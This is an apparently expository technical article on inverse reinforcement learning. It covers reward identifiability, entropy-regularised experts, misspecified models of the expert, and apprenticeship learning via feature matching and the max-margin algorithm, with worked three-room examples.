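Ng and Russell's leads compare single deviations, and they count every state once, whether the expert is there constantly or never. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, compare whole policies. They learn a mapping from features to costs such that the cheapest plan mimics the expert. Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, explain that the method makes the teacher's example cheaper than any other policy by a margin that scales with a loss. The loss L(π) is a number saying how bad a policy π is as an imitation of the example. With rewards in place of costs, the requirement is

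w·µ_E ≥ w·µ(π) + L(π) for every policy π

A maximum-margin method lets a policy that differs trivially from the example come close to the expert's value, but requires a badly wrong policy to fall far short of it. The method chooses the smallest weights that meet these conditions.

Suppose the loss is 1 for every discounted step after the start that the agent spends outside B. Staying in A and always going to C each have a loss of 9. The expert's value exceeds theirs by 9(r_B − r_A) and 9(r_B − r_C), so both reward differences must be at least 1. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), which rescales to (0, 1, 0), the same answer as before.

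If a step in A counts as only half a mistake, the requirement for A weakens to r_B − r_A ≥ 0.5, and the smallest solution becomes (0, 0.5, −0.5), which rescales to (0.5, 1, 0). With B closed, a learner using this reward stays in A, whereas a learner using the previous reward would have been indifferent between A and C. The expert's behaviour is unchanged, so the preference for A over C comes entirely from the loss, which the designer wrote.

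That may be what a designer wants, since someone building a vehicle usually knows that hitting a tree is a worse imitation of good driving than taking a slightly longer road. The designer can put such knowledge into the method through the loss. In the formulation that Oh presents in the lecture *Maximum Margin Planning Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, each training example has its own states, transition probabilities, features and loss function, so one set of weights has to account for demonstrations in several environments.

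### An expert whose mistakes carry information

An expert who sometimes ends up in A or C reveals more than one who always goes to B, provided the observer knows how the lapses come about. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. In each state the bonus is a weight α times the entropy of the choice, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero when the choice is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy for such an expert is

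π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / α ), where V(s) = α log Σ exp( Q(s,a) / α )

and both values now include the bonus. Every action has some probability, but the probability falls exponentially with the value the action gives up. As α shrinks towards zero, the expert approaches an optimal one.

Taking logarithms gives α log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and rearranging,

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′) + α log π(a|s)

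This is the formula for the feasible set of an optimal expert, except that α log π(a|s) replaces the advantage A(s,a). An optimal expert reveals only the sign of the advantage, but an observer who knows α can estimate α log π(a|s) by counting how often the expert takes each action.

Cao and colleagues prove that for every policy that gives all actions positive probability, and for every choice of one number V(s) per state, exactly one reward makes that policy optimal with V as its value function. The step that needs proof is that V, chosen arbitrarily, really is the value function of the reward computed from it. Let g(s) be the actual value function minus V(s), divided by α. The equation for the values then reduces to

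exp g(s) = Σ π(a|s) exp( γ Σ p(s′|s,a)g(s′) )

In the state where g is smallest, the right-hand side is at least exp(γ min g), so min g ≥ γ min g. Since γ is below 1, min g cannot be negative. The same argument in the state where g is largest shows that max g cannot be positive. So g is zero everywhere.

So with N states, the rewards that fit form an N-dimensional set. On the grid of 128 by 128 cells with four moves, an optimal expert revealed only the signs of 49,152 numbers. Their values are now known, and another 16,384 numbers remain free.

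The three rooms show how much the lapses can reveal. If the reward depends only on the room, everything that follows the next room's reward is worth the same wherever the agent goes, so the expert chooses each room with probability proportional to exp(γr/α). With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.9, the two rewards that an optimal expert could not separate give different frequencies:

| Reward | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C |
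|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0.9) | 16% | 44% | 40% |
| (0, 1, −1) | 24% | 67% | 9% |

The logarithm of the ratio of two frequencies gives the difference between the two rewards. An observer who does not know α still learns the differences up to a common factor, which is enough to rank A and C and to plan when B is closed.

This result depends partly on restricting the reward to depend only on the room. If the reward can depend on the action, the same frequencies could come from an expert who doesn't care which room it is in but enjoys choosing B. Setting V to zero in the formula produces this expert, which considers only the present step. According to Cao and colleagues, many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted expert.

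### Two levels of patience or two environments

An expert who likes being in B and one who likes choosing B respond differently to a change in the discount factor. If the reward is for being in a room, it arrives one step after the choice, so the log odds of choosing B over C are γ(r_B − r_C)/α. If the reward is for the action, the log odds do not depend on γ. If the expert were observed again at γ = 0.45, the log odds would be halved in the first case and unchanged in the second.

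Cao and colleagues show that this works in general: demonstrations for the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can fix the reward up to an added constant. To see what "sufficiently different" has to mean, apply the formula to both sets of demonstrations, with subscripts 1 and 2. Both must give the same reward, so for every state and action

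V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′|s,a)V₁(s′) + α log π₁(a|s) = V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′|s,a)V₂(s′) + α log π₂(a|s)

With N states and M actions, these are N × M linear equations in 2N unknowns. Suppose V₁ and V₂ solve them, and adding D₁ to V₁ and D₂ to V₂ gives another solution. Then

D₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′|s,a)D₁(s′) = D₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′|s,a)D₂(s′)

for every state and action. Constant D₁ and D₂ can always satisfy this, and they correspond to adding a constant to the reward. The demonstrations identify the reward up to a constant exactly when nothing else satisfies it.

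In the three rooms, any two different discount factors pass this test. Watching the expert once with B open and once with B locked (so "go to B" leaves the agent where it is) also passes. An environment where the agent's actions don't affect the next state fails, however many discount factors the observer tries, because for any D₁ there is a D₂ that balances the equation. The expert's choices there reflect only immediate rewards and give no information about how it values the states.

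These results require the reward for each state and action to stay the same when the environment changes. If the true reward depends on the state an action leads to, locking the door changes the expected reward for "go to B", and the two sets of demonstrations no longer share one r(s,a). Changing the discount factor avoids that problem, but an experimenter cannot simply tell a person to be more patient. For an expert who maximises expected reward, raising the chance that the task stops after each step would have an effect similar to lowering the discount factor.

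Amin and Singh still assume that the expert acts optimally and that the reward depends only on the state, but they let the learner choose the environments. For example, a psychologist can rearrange a mouse's maze, and a researcher can ask a driver to cross several kinds of terrain. Each experiment adds linear inequalities, and the remaining candidates are the rewards that satisfy all of them. Amin and Singh prove that if the learner can set any transition probabilities for the given states and actions, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover everything about the reward except an added constant and its scale.

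A version with three rooms and two buttons makes the logarithm plausible. Let the true reward be (0, 1, 0.9) for rooms A, B and C. In an initial experiment, one button leads to A and the other to C from every room, and the expert's preference for C places the reward on the path (0, 1, y). In later trials, one button leads to C and the other leads to B with probability p and to A otherwise. Because each button has the same effect in every room, the expert presses the button for C exactly when y is greater than p. It chooses C at p = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the other button at p = 0.9375. After these four trials y lies between 0.875 and 0.9375, and each further trial halves the interval.

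Few experimenters have that much control. For a fixed list of available environments, Amin and Singh relate the choice of environment to a known class of optimisation problems, and show that always picking the one that looks most informative is within logarithmic factors of the best strategy. In either setting, the expert has to understand each new environment and act optimally in it. A mouse that has not yet learnt the new maze would supply false inequalities, which can permanently exclude the true reward.

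### Recent methods and their assumptions

Several papers since 2025 propose ways to resolve the ambiguity. If a method would give the same answer from the same data even if the expert's reward were different, it has chosen that answer by convention.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, assume an entropy-regularised expert and estimate its policy from a trajectory. They then choose one compatible reward by a least-squares criterion that weights states and actions by how often the expert visits them. This "canonical" reward is unique, and they prove bounds on how far an estimate from limited data can be from it. More demonstrations bring the estimate closer to the canonical reward, but the bounds do not cover the estimate's distance from the expert's actual reward, which could be any of the compatible rewards.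 They write that their step selects a representative and does not remove the equivalence between rewards.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank*, let the reward change over time. Their expert is again entropy-regularised, and its task lasts a fixed number of steps. Because the reward can differ at every step, the ambiguity is one free number per state and step. They look for the reward that explains the behaviour with the fewest changes over time. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each interval for as long as some unchanging reward explains the behaviour in it, then starting a new one. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes and takes polynomial time. Their other assumption is that a few unknown features account for the rewards at all times. Finding the smallest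 number of features amounts to minimising the rank of a matrix, which they approach by solving an easier convex problem.

Whether an assumption of few changes counts as evidence depends on the reason for making it. If someone knows independently that the expert wanted the same thing throughout, the assumption adds information. An expert with ten steps left gives more weight to the future than one with two steps left, so the same person observed at different distances from the deadline can serve as two experts with different discount factors. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which an unchanging reward is identifiable over a fixed number of steps. If nobody has such knowledge, and the user prefers few changes because they are easier to interpret, the assumption is a selection rule like Ng and Russell's penalty. Shehab and colleagues give both kinds of reason. In their gridworld experiments,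 the recovered rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those of existing methods, which supports the assumption for tasks that resemble those grids.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead observe several imperfect demonstrators and assume that someone can state an upper limit on each one's regret. A reward remains a candidate if every demonstrator's regret under it is within the stated limit. The method doesn't need a model of how the demonstrators make mistakes.

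Such limits can rule out rewards that an optimal expert's behaviour cannot. For example, if the room rewards are scaled to run from 0 to 1, one demonstrator might always go to B and be optimal, while another always goes to C with a regret of at most 0.9. The second demonstrator's regret is 9(r_B − r_C), so C's reward must be at least 0.9. Only the stretch from (0, 1, 0.9) onwards remains of the path from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1). The reward (0, 1, −1) is also ruled out, because after rescaling to (0.5, 1, 0), always going to C would have a regret of 9.

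Adding a demonstrator cannot enlarge the set of surviving rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to its stated limit, on states and actions that no other demonstrator visited. They also bound the regret that the best policy could have under any surviving reward. The bound is small if some weighted average of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy and the same weighted average of their limits is low. Another theorem replaces closeness to the best policy with a condition on how varied the demonstrations are. At best, these guarantees place the surviving rewards inside the set that a perfect expert would have left. A constant reward always survives, because every policy has zero regret under it. To choose among the surviving rewards, Kim and colleagues add other criteria, one of which is related to Lazzati and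 Metelli's proposal to average over feasible rewards.

The theorems depend on the stated limits being true. In the example, a limit of 0.5 for the second demonstrator would have excluded the reward (0, 1, 0.9) even if it was the right one. So someone has to know roughly how much the demonstrators lose under a reward that nobody has yet identified. That is plausible when there is an outside measure of skill, such as a chess player's rating, but harder to defend for the human raters of language models, an example Kim and colleagues give.

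### When the model of the expert is wrong

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the two are related, which is the starting point of AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023). The results above assume that the expert is optimal, errs in the way implied by the entropy bonus, or stays within a stated limit. An observer might hope to avoid such an assumption by learning both the expert's reward and how it plans.

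Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this cannot work from behaviour alone. They treat a policy as the product of a reward and a planner, which is any procedure, rational or not, that turns a reward into behaviour. Many planner-reward pairs give the same policy. For example, an agent that maximises the reward (0, 1, −1) goes to B, as does one that minimises (0, −1, 1) and one that has no reward and goes to B by reflex. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, singled out the pair in which the reward is the exact opposite of the true one.

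Amin and Singh's experiments cannot distinguish an agent that maximises (0, 1, −1) from one that minimises (0, −1, 1), because both make the same choices in every environment. If a learner settles on the second explanation and then tries to help by maximising (0, −1, 1), it will go to C, the worst of the three rooms under the true reward.

The reversed explanation is hardly more complicated than the true one, since it only needs a "minimise" in place of a "maximise" and a few changes of sign. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even with a reasonable preference for simple pairs, an observer cannot distinguish the true pair from others that lead to high regret. They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply. One such assumption could be that people mostly do what serves their ends, and another that expressions of regret point to mistakes. These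 assumptions can still be reasonable. For example, it is a good guess that a professional driver on a familiar road is near-optimal, but the observer brings that guess to the data and cannot confirm it by watching more driving.

The observer must also ask how far an error in the chosen model can distort the inferred reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate argue that some error is unavoidable, since fully explaining how human preferences produce behaviour would settle most of the main questions of several sciences. Most methods assume exponential discounting and indifference to risk, but psychologists find that people discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and gradually over long ones, and are often sensitive to risk. Skalse and Abate derive exact conditions under which departures from the standard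 models leave the inferred reward sound. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the reward and better models to smaller ones.

In the three rooms, an expert's lapses of attention can reverse the inferred ranking of two rooms. Suppose the expert has the reward (0, 1, 0.9) and chooses noisily as before, but overlooks room C in half of its decisions. It then chooses A about 21.5 per cent of the time, B 58.6 per cent and C 19.9 per cent. An observer who doesn't know about the lapses and applies the formula for the entropy-regularised expert infers the reward (0, 1, −0.08). The reward for B is exactly right, and the error in C's reward is harmless while B is open. If B is closed, a learner using the inferred reward stays in A, although C is far better. More demonstrations would make the observer more confident in the wrong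 reward for C.

Skalse and Abate note that such errors matter less when the aim is imitation.

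## Replacing the search for a reward with a bound on the worst-case loss

A learner that only has to imitate an expert does not need to identify the expert's reward. In Abbeel and Ng's formulation, the learner is given the environment, the features φ and the expert's feature expectations µ_E, and must find a policy whose value is close to the expert's under the unknown true reward w*·φ. Their algorithm guesses a reward in every round, but its guarantee holds even if all the guesses are wrong, because it depends only on how closely the learner's feature expectations match the expert's.

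### From feature expectations to values

The learner's loss relative to the expert is w*·(µ_E − µ(π)). The learner can estimate the vector in brackets but does not know w*. A limit on the length of w* is enough to bound the product. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, and a cosine lies between −1 and 1. This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it gives, for any w,

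|w·µ(π) − w·µ_E| = |w·(µ(π) − µ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖µ(π) − µ_E‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Abbeel and Ng require ‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1. Squaring the sum of the absolute weights gives the sum of the squares plus some products that are never negative, so ‖w*‖₂ ≤ ‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1. If µ(π) is within a distance ε of µ_E, the two values therefore differ by at most ε.

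Suppose the expert in the three rooms always goes to B. At the start of each episode, the learner chooses the policy "always go to B" with probability 0.9 and "always go to C" with probability 0.1. Its feature expectations are (1, 8.1, 0.9) and the expert's are (1, 9, 0), a distance of about 1.27. The expert's behaviour is consistent with both the reward (0, 1, 0.9) and the reward (0, 1, −1). Scaling each so that its absolute values sum to 1 gives (0, 0.53, 0.47) and (0, 0.5, −0.5). The learner loses about 0.05 under the first and 0.9 under the second. Both losses are below 1.27, without the learner having to identify the expert's reward.

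The guarantee holds only on average over the start distribution. Suppose episodes start in A or B with equal probability, and the expert stays where it starts. A learner that always moves to the other room and stays there has the same feature expectations, (5, 5, 0). But if A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, the expert collects 10 from a start in A and the learner collects 1. The learner makes up the difference in episodes that start in B. Gammelli and colleagues rule out such a gap by requiring the feature expectations to be close from every starting state separately.

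The inequality also assumes that the features can express the true reward. If they miss it by at most e in each state, the error can change the values of the expert's and learner's policies by up to e/(1 − γ) each, so the loss can increase by up to 2e/(1 − γ). Abbeel and Ng describe this as graceful degradation, because the extra loss is proportional to the size of the error. The factor 2/(1 − γ) is 20 when γ = 0.9 and 200 when γ = 0.99. In the earlier case of a single feature that is 1 in both B and C, the closest linear fit to the reward (0, 1, 0) gives both rooms 0.5, so e is 0.5 and the extra loss could be 10 when γ = 0.9. A learner that matches the expert's feature total by always going to C loses 9.

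### The worst-case loss is a distance

No smaller limit than ‖µ_E − µ(π)‖₂ would hold for every reward with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. Write d for µ_E − µ(π). If d is not zero, the vector d/‖d‖₂ has length 1, so it is one of the allowed choices of w, and under it the loss is d·d/‖d‖₂ = ‖d‖₂. Therefore

max over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of w·(µ_E − µ(π)) = ‖µ_E − µ(π)‖₂

If d is zero, both sides are zero. In the example, the worst reward is about (0, 0.71, −0.71). It favours B over C as strongly as the limit on its length allows and gives a loss of 1.27.

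A policy that minimises the worst-case loss is therefore one whose feature expectations are as close as possible to the expert's. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces feature matching as one way to define "similar behaviour", whereas here it follows from minimising the worst-case loss in value. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) generalise this approach in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*. They choose a class of cost functions and look for the policy that minimises the largest excess cost over the expert across that class. When the class consists of linear costs with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, this largest excess is the distance between the policy's feature expectations and the expert's, and minimising it is Abbeel and Ng's problem.

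### The largest margin equals the smallest distance

So far the learner's policy was fixed and the reward varied. One can also fix a reward and ask by how much the expert beats every policy available to the learner. This is the reward's margin. Let M be the set of feature expectations the learner can reach by mixing some finite collection of policies. M is convex, because a mixture of two mixtures is another mixture, and it is closed and bounded. The largest margin any reward can achieve is then the distance from µ_E to M:

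max over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of [ min over µ in M of w·(µ_E − µ) ] = min over µ in M of ‖µ_E − µ‖₂

To prove this, let µ* be the point of M nearest to µ_E, and let D be its distance from µ_E. No margin can exceed D, because the expert's lead over µ* is w·(µ_E − µ*), which is at most D by Cauchy–Schwarz.

It remains to find a reward with a margin of D. If D is zero, the zero reward will do. Otherwise take w = (µ_E − µ*)/D, which has length 1. Let µ be any other point of M. Since M is convex, it contains the whole line segment from µ* to µ, and no point on that segment is nearer to µ_E than µ* is. For t between 0 and 1, this means

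‖µ_E − µ* − t(µ − µ*)‖² ≥ D²

Multiplying out the left-hand side gives D² − 2t(µ_E − µ*)·(µ − µ*) + t²‖µ − µ*‖². Subtract D² from both sides, divide by t, and let t shrink to zero. What remains is (µ_E − µ*)·(µ − µ*) ≤ 0. Then

(µ_E − µ*)·(µ_E − µ) = D² − (µ_E − µ*)·(µ − µ*) ≥ D²

and dividing by D gives w·(µ_E − µ) ≥ D. The expert therefore leads every point of M by at least D under this reward. The lecture notes *Convex Separation Theorems* use the same nearest-point argument to show that a plane can separate a closed convex set from a point outside it.

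Suppose the learner has only two policies, "stay in A" and "always go to C", and the expert always goes to B. Each policy is 12.73 from the expert. The nearest point of M is the equal mixture of the two, (5.5, 0, 4.5), which is 11.02 away. The corresponding reward is about (−0.41, 0.82, −0.41), and under it the expert beats both policies by 11.02. Mixing reduces the worst-case loss because no single reward can make both policies as bad as each can be separately. Without mixtures the identity would fail, since the smallest distance would be 12.73 and the largest margin would still be 11.02.

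The identity also means the learner can choose how to act before knowing the reward. If no reward has a margin above ε, then for each reward the learner has a policy that comes within ε of the expert, but it may need a different policy for each one. By the identity, a single mixture of policies comes within ε under every reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) describe this as a game between a player who picks the reward and a player who picks the policy. They call finding the reward inverse reinforcement learning and finding the policy apprenticeship learning, and both problems have the same value.

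The learner can use such a mixture without drawing a policy at the start of each episode. Zahavy and colleagues cite Syed, Bowling and Schapire's theorem that any mixture can be converted into a single policy that randomises at each step and has the same feature expectations. In each state, this policy chooses an action with probability proportional to the expected discounted number of times the mixture takes that action there. For the fair mixture of A and C, the policy stays in A with probability 10/11 at each step, moves to C with probability 1/11, and then stays in C.

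With exact feature expectations and every policy available, µ_E is itself in M, and both sides of the identity are zero. The identity is useful while the learner has only a few policies, as during Abbeel and Ng's procedure. It also applies when µ_E is estimated from a few demonstrations, because the estimate may not correspond to any possible policy. In these cases, the reward with the largest margin shows how the expert differs from what the learner can do so far. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes this reward as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner's earlier policies. In the example, it makes A and C equally bad because of the two policies the learner happened to have, so it is no evidence about how the expert ranks those rooms.

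### Why degenerate rewards become harmless

The zero reward is a problem when searching for the expert's reward, but it doesn't affect the worst-case loss. Its loss is w·(µ_E − µ(π)) = 0, and the maximum loss over the candidate rewards is never negative, so including it changes nothing. A constant reward in the three rooms also gives a loss of zero. Under a nearly zero reward such as (0, 0.001, 0), the loss is at most 0.009. Potential shaping, where the features can express it, also cancels out of the loss because the expert and the learner start from the same distribution.

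Most of the ambiguity does not cancel like this. For example, the rewards (0, 1, 0.9) and (0, 1, −1) give different losses. But the learner no longer has to choose between them, because a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations has the same value as the expert's policy under both.

The limit on ‖w‖₂ is needed because rewards have no natural unit. Without it, any policy that failed to match the expert exactly would have an infinite worst-case loss, since one could make the worst reward arbitrarily large. Zahavy and colleagues note that fixing the length of w at 1 loses no generality, because scaling a reward does not change the resulting policy. But scaling does change the size of the loss. If the true weights have length 100, a policy at a distance of 1.27 from the expert could lose 127, so a numerical guarantee means little without a limit on how large the rewards can be.

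The derivation does not assume that the expert is optimal. The maximum covers the whole ball of rewards, including those under which the expert performs badly. Consider an expert who picks one of the three rooms at random at the start and always goes there. Its feature expectations are (4, 3, 3), which lie inside the triangle, so it is optimal only if all three rooms have the same reward. An observer who assumed optimality would therefore conclude that the rewards are equal and that every policy has zero loss. But if the true reward is (0, 1, 0) and the expert is bad at the task, "always go to C" collects 0, while the expert and any learner that matches its feature expectations collect 3.

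For the same reason, the learner needs no model of the expert's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity between an agent that maximises a reward and one that minimises its opposite doesn't affect the bound, which holds under both rewards. But if the expert minimises its own reward, a learner that matches it will do just as badly.

### The price of matching

Matching the expert's feature expectations is sufficient but not necessary for matching its value. Suppose the rewards are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the expert always goes to C, which is worth 2.9. A learner that with probability 1/3 always goes to B, and otherwise stays in A, has feature expectations (7, 3, 0) and a value of 1.4 + 1.5 = 2.9. Its feature expectations are 11.2 away from the expert's, almost the largest distance possible in this environment. Someone who knew the reward would accept either policy, but a learner that doesn't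 know it has to treat the difference in feature expectations as a possible loss.

Matching feature expectations also does not give the learner a reward function it can rely on. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the gap in feature expectations the "value loss" and notes that closing it may not yield an accurate reward.

The more serious drawback arises when the expert is mediocre. With the same rewards, always going to B is worth 4.7, while the expert's policy is worth 2.9. But the feature expectations of always going to B are 12.73 away from the expert's, so a learner that minimises this distance will go to C instead. Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the guarantee makes the apprentice do almost as well as the expert, but also "almost as badly". Abbeel and Ng write in their conclusion that the policy found will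 be comparable to the expert's or better. If its feature expectations are within ε of the expert's and ‖w*‖₂ ≤ 1, it can be better by at most ε.

No algorithm can avoid this, because the ball contains −w whenever it contains w, and any gain over the expert under w is an equal loss under −w. A policy that is at least as good as the expert under every reward in the ball must therefore be exactly as good under all of them, which requires µ(π) = µ_E. To do better, the learner needs some reason to exclude −w. Syed and Schapire provide one by assuming that the user knows which features are desirable. Assuming that the expert is optimal also narrows the range of rewards, but it brings back the assumption that the bound had made unnecessary.

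### Two limits on the weights

Abbeel and Ng assume ‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1 for the true reward, but their algorithm searches over all rewards with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The guarantee still holds because the larger set contains the smaller one, but it is looser than necessary because the worst case can be a reward that their assumption excludes. For example, the worst-case reward for the learner that goes to C in a tenth of its episodes was (0, 0.71, −0.71), whose absolute values add up to 1.41, above the assumed limit of 1.

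Under the limit they actually assume, the worst-case loss is the largest gap in any single feature. Write dᵢ for the entries of µ_E − µ(π). Then

w·d ≤ Σ |wᵢ||dᵢ| ≤ max |dᵢ| × Σ |wᵢ| ≤ max |dᵢ|

and a reward that puts all its weight on the feature with the largest gap, with the right sign, achieves this value. For the same learner, the worst-case loss drops from 1.27 to 0.9. With k features, the length of d can be up to √k times its largest entry, so on Abbeel and Ng's grid with 64 features the distance may overstate the worst-case loss by a factor of up to eight.

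The margin also equals the distance for this pair of measures when the number of features is finite. *A Counterexample and Fix to a Minimum Distance Duality Theorem* (Rotkowitz, 2015) gives a counterexample with infinitely many coordinates. In it, a point lies at a distance of 1 from a subspace, but the weights must tend to zero along the coordinates, and no such weights give a positive margin.

The choice of limit can also change which policy looks best. When the learner had only "stay in A" and "always go to C", the fair mixture was uniquely best by ordinary distance. By the largest single gap, every mixture of the two has a worst-case loss of 9, because none of them ever visits B.

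## The max-margin and projection algorithms step by step

If the learner knew the feature expectations of every deterministic policy, it could search for the mixture nearest to µ_E. The three rooms have only 27 such policies, but Zahavy and colleagues note that the number grows exponentially with the number of states. For a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four moves, the number has almost 10,000 digits. Abbeel and Ng therefore give two algorithms that find policies one at a time. In each round, the learner guesses a reward and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find the best policy for it. The learner stops when some mixture of the policies found so far has feature expectations close enough to µ_E.

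### The max-margin loop

The first algorithm, which Abbeel and Ng call the max-margin method, runs until the learner is within a chosen tolerance ε of the expert:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations µ₀.
2. Find the weight vector w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, find an optimal policy for the reward w·φ, compute its feature expectations, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

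In round i the collection holds i policies, with feature expectations µ₀ to µᵢ₋₁. Step 2 is then the problem

maximise t
subject to w·µ_E ≥ w·µⱼ + t for j = 0, …, i − 1
and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1

Each policy adds one constraint, so t is the expert's lead over the policy that comes closest to the expert. Ng and Russell's method needed only a linear program, but this problem needs a quadratic program because the limit on the ordinary length of w involves squares.

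The new policy from step 4 is optimal for w·φ, so it does at least as well as the expert under that reward, provided the learner can do everything the expert can. Once this policy is in the collection, w no longer gives the expert a lead over every policy in it, so step 2 has to find a different reward. Because the largest margin equals the smallest distance, t is also the distance from µ_E to the nearest mixture of the learner's policies.

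### An expert who divides its episodes between B and C

Suppose the expert picks room B with probability 0.6 or room C with probability 0.4 at the start of each episode, then goes there and stays. The expert's feature expectations are 0.6 × (1, 9, 0) + 0.4 × (1, 0, 9) = (1, 5.4, 3.6). If the learner's first policy is "stay in A", the loop runs as follows.

| Round | Policies so far | Nearest mixture | w | t | New policy |
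|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (10, 0, 0) | (−0.81, 0.49, 0.32) | 11.10 | Always go to B |
| 2 | A, B | (2.8, 7.2, 0) | (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82) | 4.41 | Always go to C |
| 3 | A, B, C | (1, 5.4, 3.6) | (0, 0, 0), among others | 0 | None |

In round 1 there is only one policy to compare with the expert. The expert's margin over it is largest when w points from (10, 0, 0) to µ_E. The vector between these points is (−9, 5.4, 3.6), and dividing it by its length, 11.10, gives w. The reward is highest in B, so the optimal policy is to go there.

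In round 2 the learner can mix two policies. Its mixtures lie on the line segment between (10, 0, 0) and (1, 9, 0), and the mixture nearest µ_E uses "always go to B" in 80 per cent of episodes. Subtracting this mixture from µ_E now gives (−1.8, −1.8, 3.6), which has length 4.41. Under the corresponding reward, "stay in A" and "always go to B" are both worth −4.08 and the expert's policy is worth 0.33, so the expert leads both by 4.41. Only C has a positive reward, so the learner adds "always go to C".

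With all three policies, the learner can match the expert exactly. The mixture gives probability 0.6 to B, 0.4 to C and nothing to A. No reward puts the expert ahead of all three policies, so t is zero and the loop stops.

The result of each round depends on the starting policy. If the learner starts with "always go to B", the first margin is 5.09 and the second policy is "always go to C". These two policies are enough to match the expert, so the loop stops in round 2 and the learner never tries staying in A.

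The loop has to keep track of its earlier policies. The Arbital post on apprenticeship learning and mimicry warns that a learner that compares the expert only with its latest policy may cycle between policies, and that happens with this expert. The expert spends more time in C than "always go to B" does, so the reward favours C and the learner switches to "always go to C". The expert spends more time in B than that policy does, so the learner switches back. It alternates between the two policies forever, and neither comes closer than 5.09 to the expert.

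### The same step as a support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) is a method for separating two classes of points with a flat boundary, placed so that the empty strip between the classes is as wide as possible. Abbeel and Ng observe that step 2 is the same problem if one gives µ_E the label 1 and every earlier policy's feature expectations the label −1. In its standard form, an SVM finds the shortest vector u, together with a number b, such that

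u·µ_E + b ≥ 1
u·µⱼ + b ≤ −1 for every earlier policy j

Subtracting the second line from the first gives u·(µ_E − µⱼ) ≥ 2. Dividing both sides by ‖u‖₂ shows that, under the unit vector w = u/‖u‖₂, the expert leads every earlier policy by at least 2/‖u‖₂. The shortest u therefore gives the largest margin, t = 2/‖u‖₂. b only positions the boundary and doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

In round 2 of the example, u is about (−0.185, −0.185, 0.370) and b is about 0.852. The expert then scores 1, while "stay in A" and "always go to B" both score −1. The length of u is 0.454, so the margin is 2/0.454 = 4.41, the same as before.

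In *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers*, Bennett and Bredensteiner (2000) describe the same link between margin and distance for any two separable classes. The distance is measured between the classes' convex hulls, where a class's hull is the smallest convex set that contains it. In *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers*, Crisp and Burges add that the best boundary bisects the shortest line between the hulls. Here one hull is the single point µ_E and the other is the set of mixtures the learner can form.

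When µ_E lies inside the learner's hull, as in round 3, no u satisfies the SVM's conditions. Some mixture of the learner's policies then has the same feature expectations as the expert, so for any u the expert's value equals the weighted average of those policies' values and cannot exceed all of them. Allowing the SVM to misclassify a few points does not help. Crisp and Burges study a version that does this by shrinking each hull, and prove that it has a non-zero solution only if the hulls do not overlap when shrunk as far as the method permits. With just one point in one class, the method permits no shrinking, so the only solution is w = 0. That is a failure for someone who wants a classifier, but in Abbeel and Ng's loop it means that the learner can already match the expert.

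In SVM terms, the Arbital post describes step 4 as a search for a policy that the classifier will label as the expert. In round 2, "always go to C" is worth 6.94 under the learner's reward, compared with 0.33 for the expert. The classifier therefore rates it as more like the expert than the expert's own policy, because it has only learnt that the expert visits C and the earlier policies do not.

The same post describes a problem that arises when the learner cannot do everything the expert can. In its example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do. The classifier may then use star collection to tell the human from the learner. A learner trained on that reward will chase stars it cannot get and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways.

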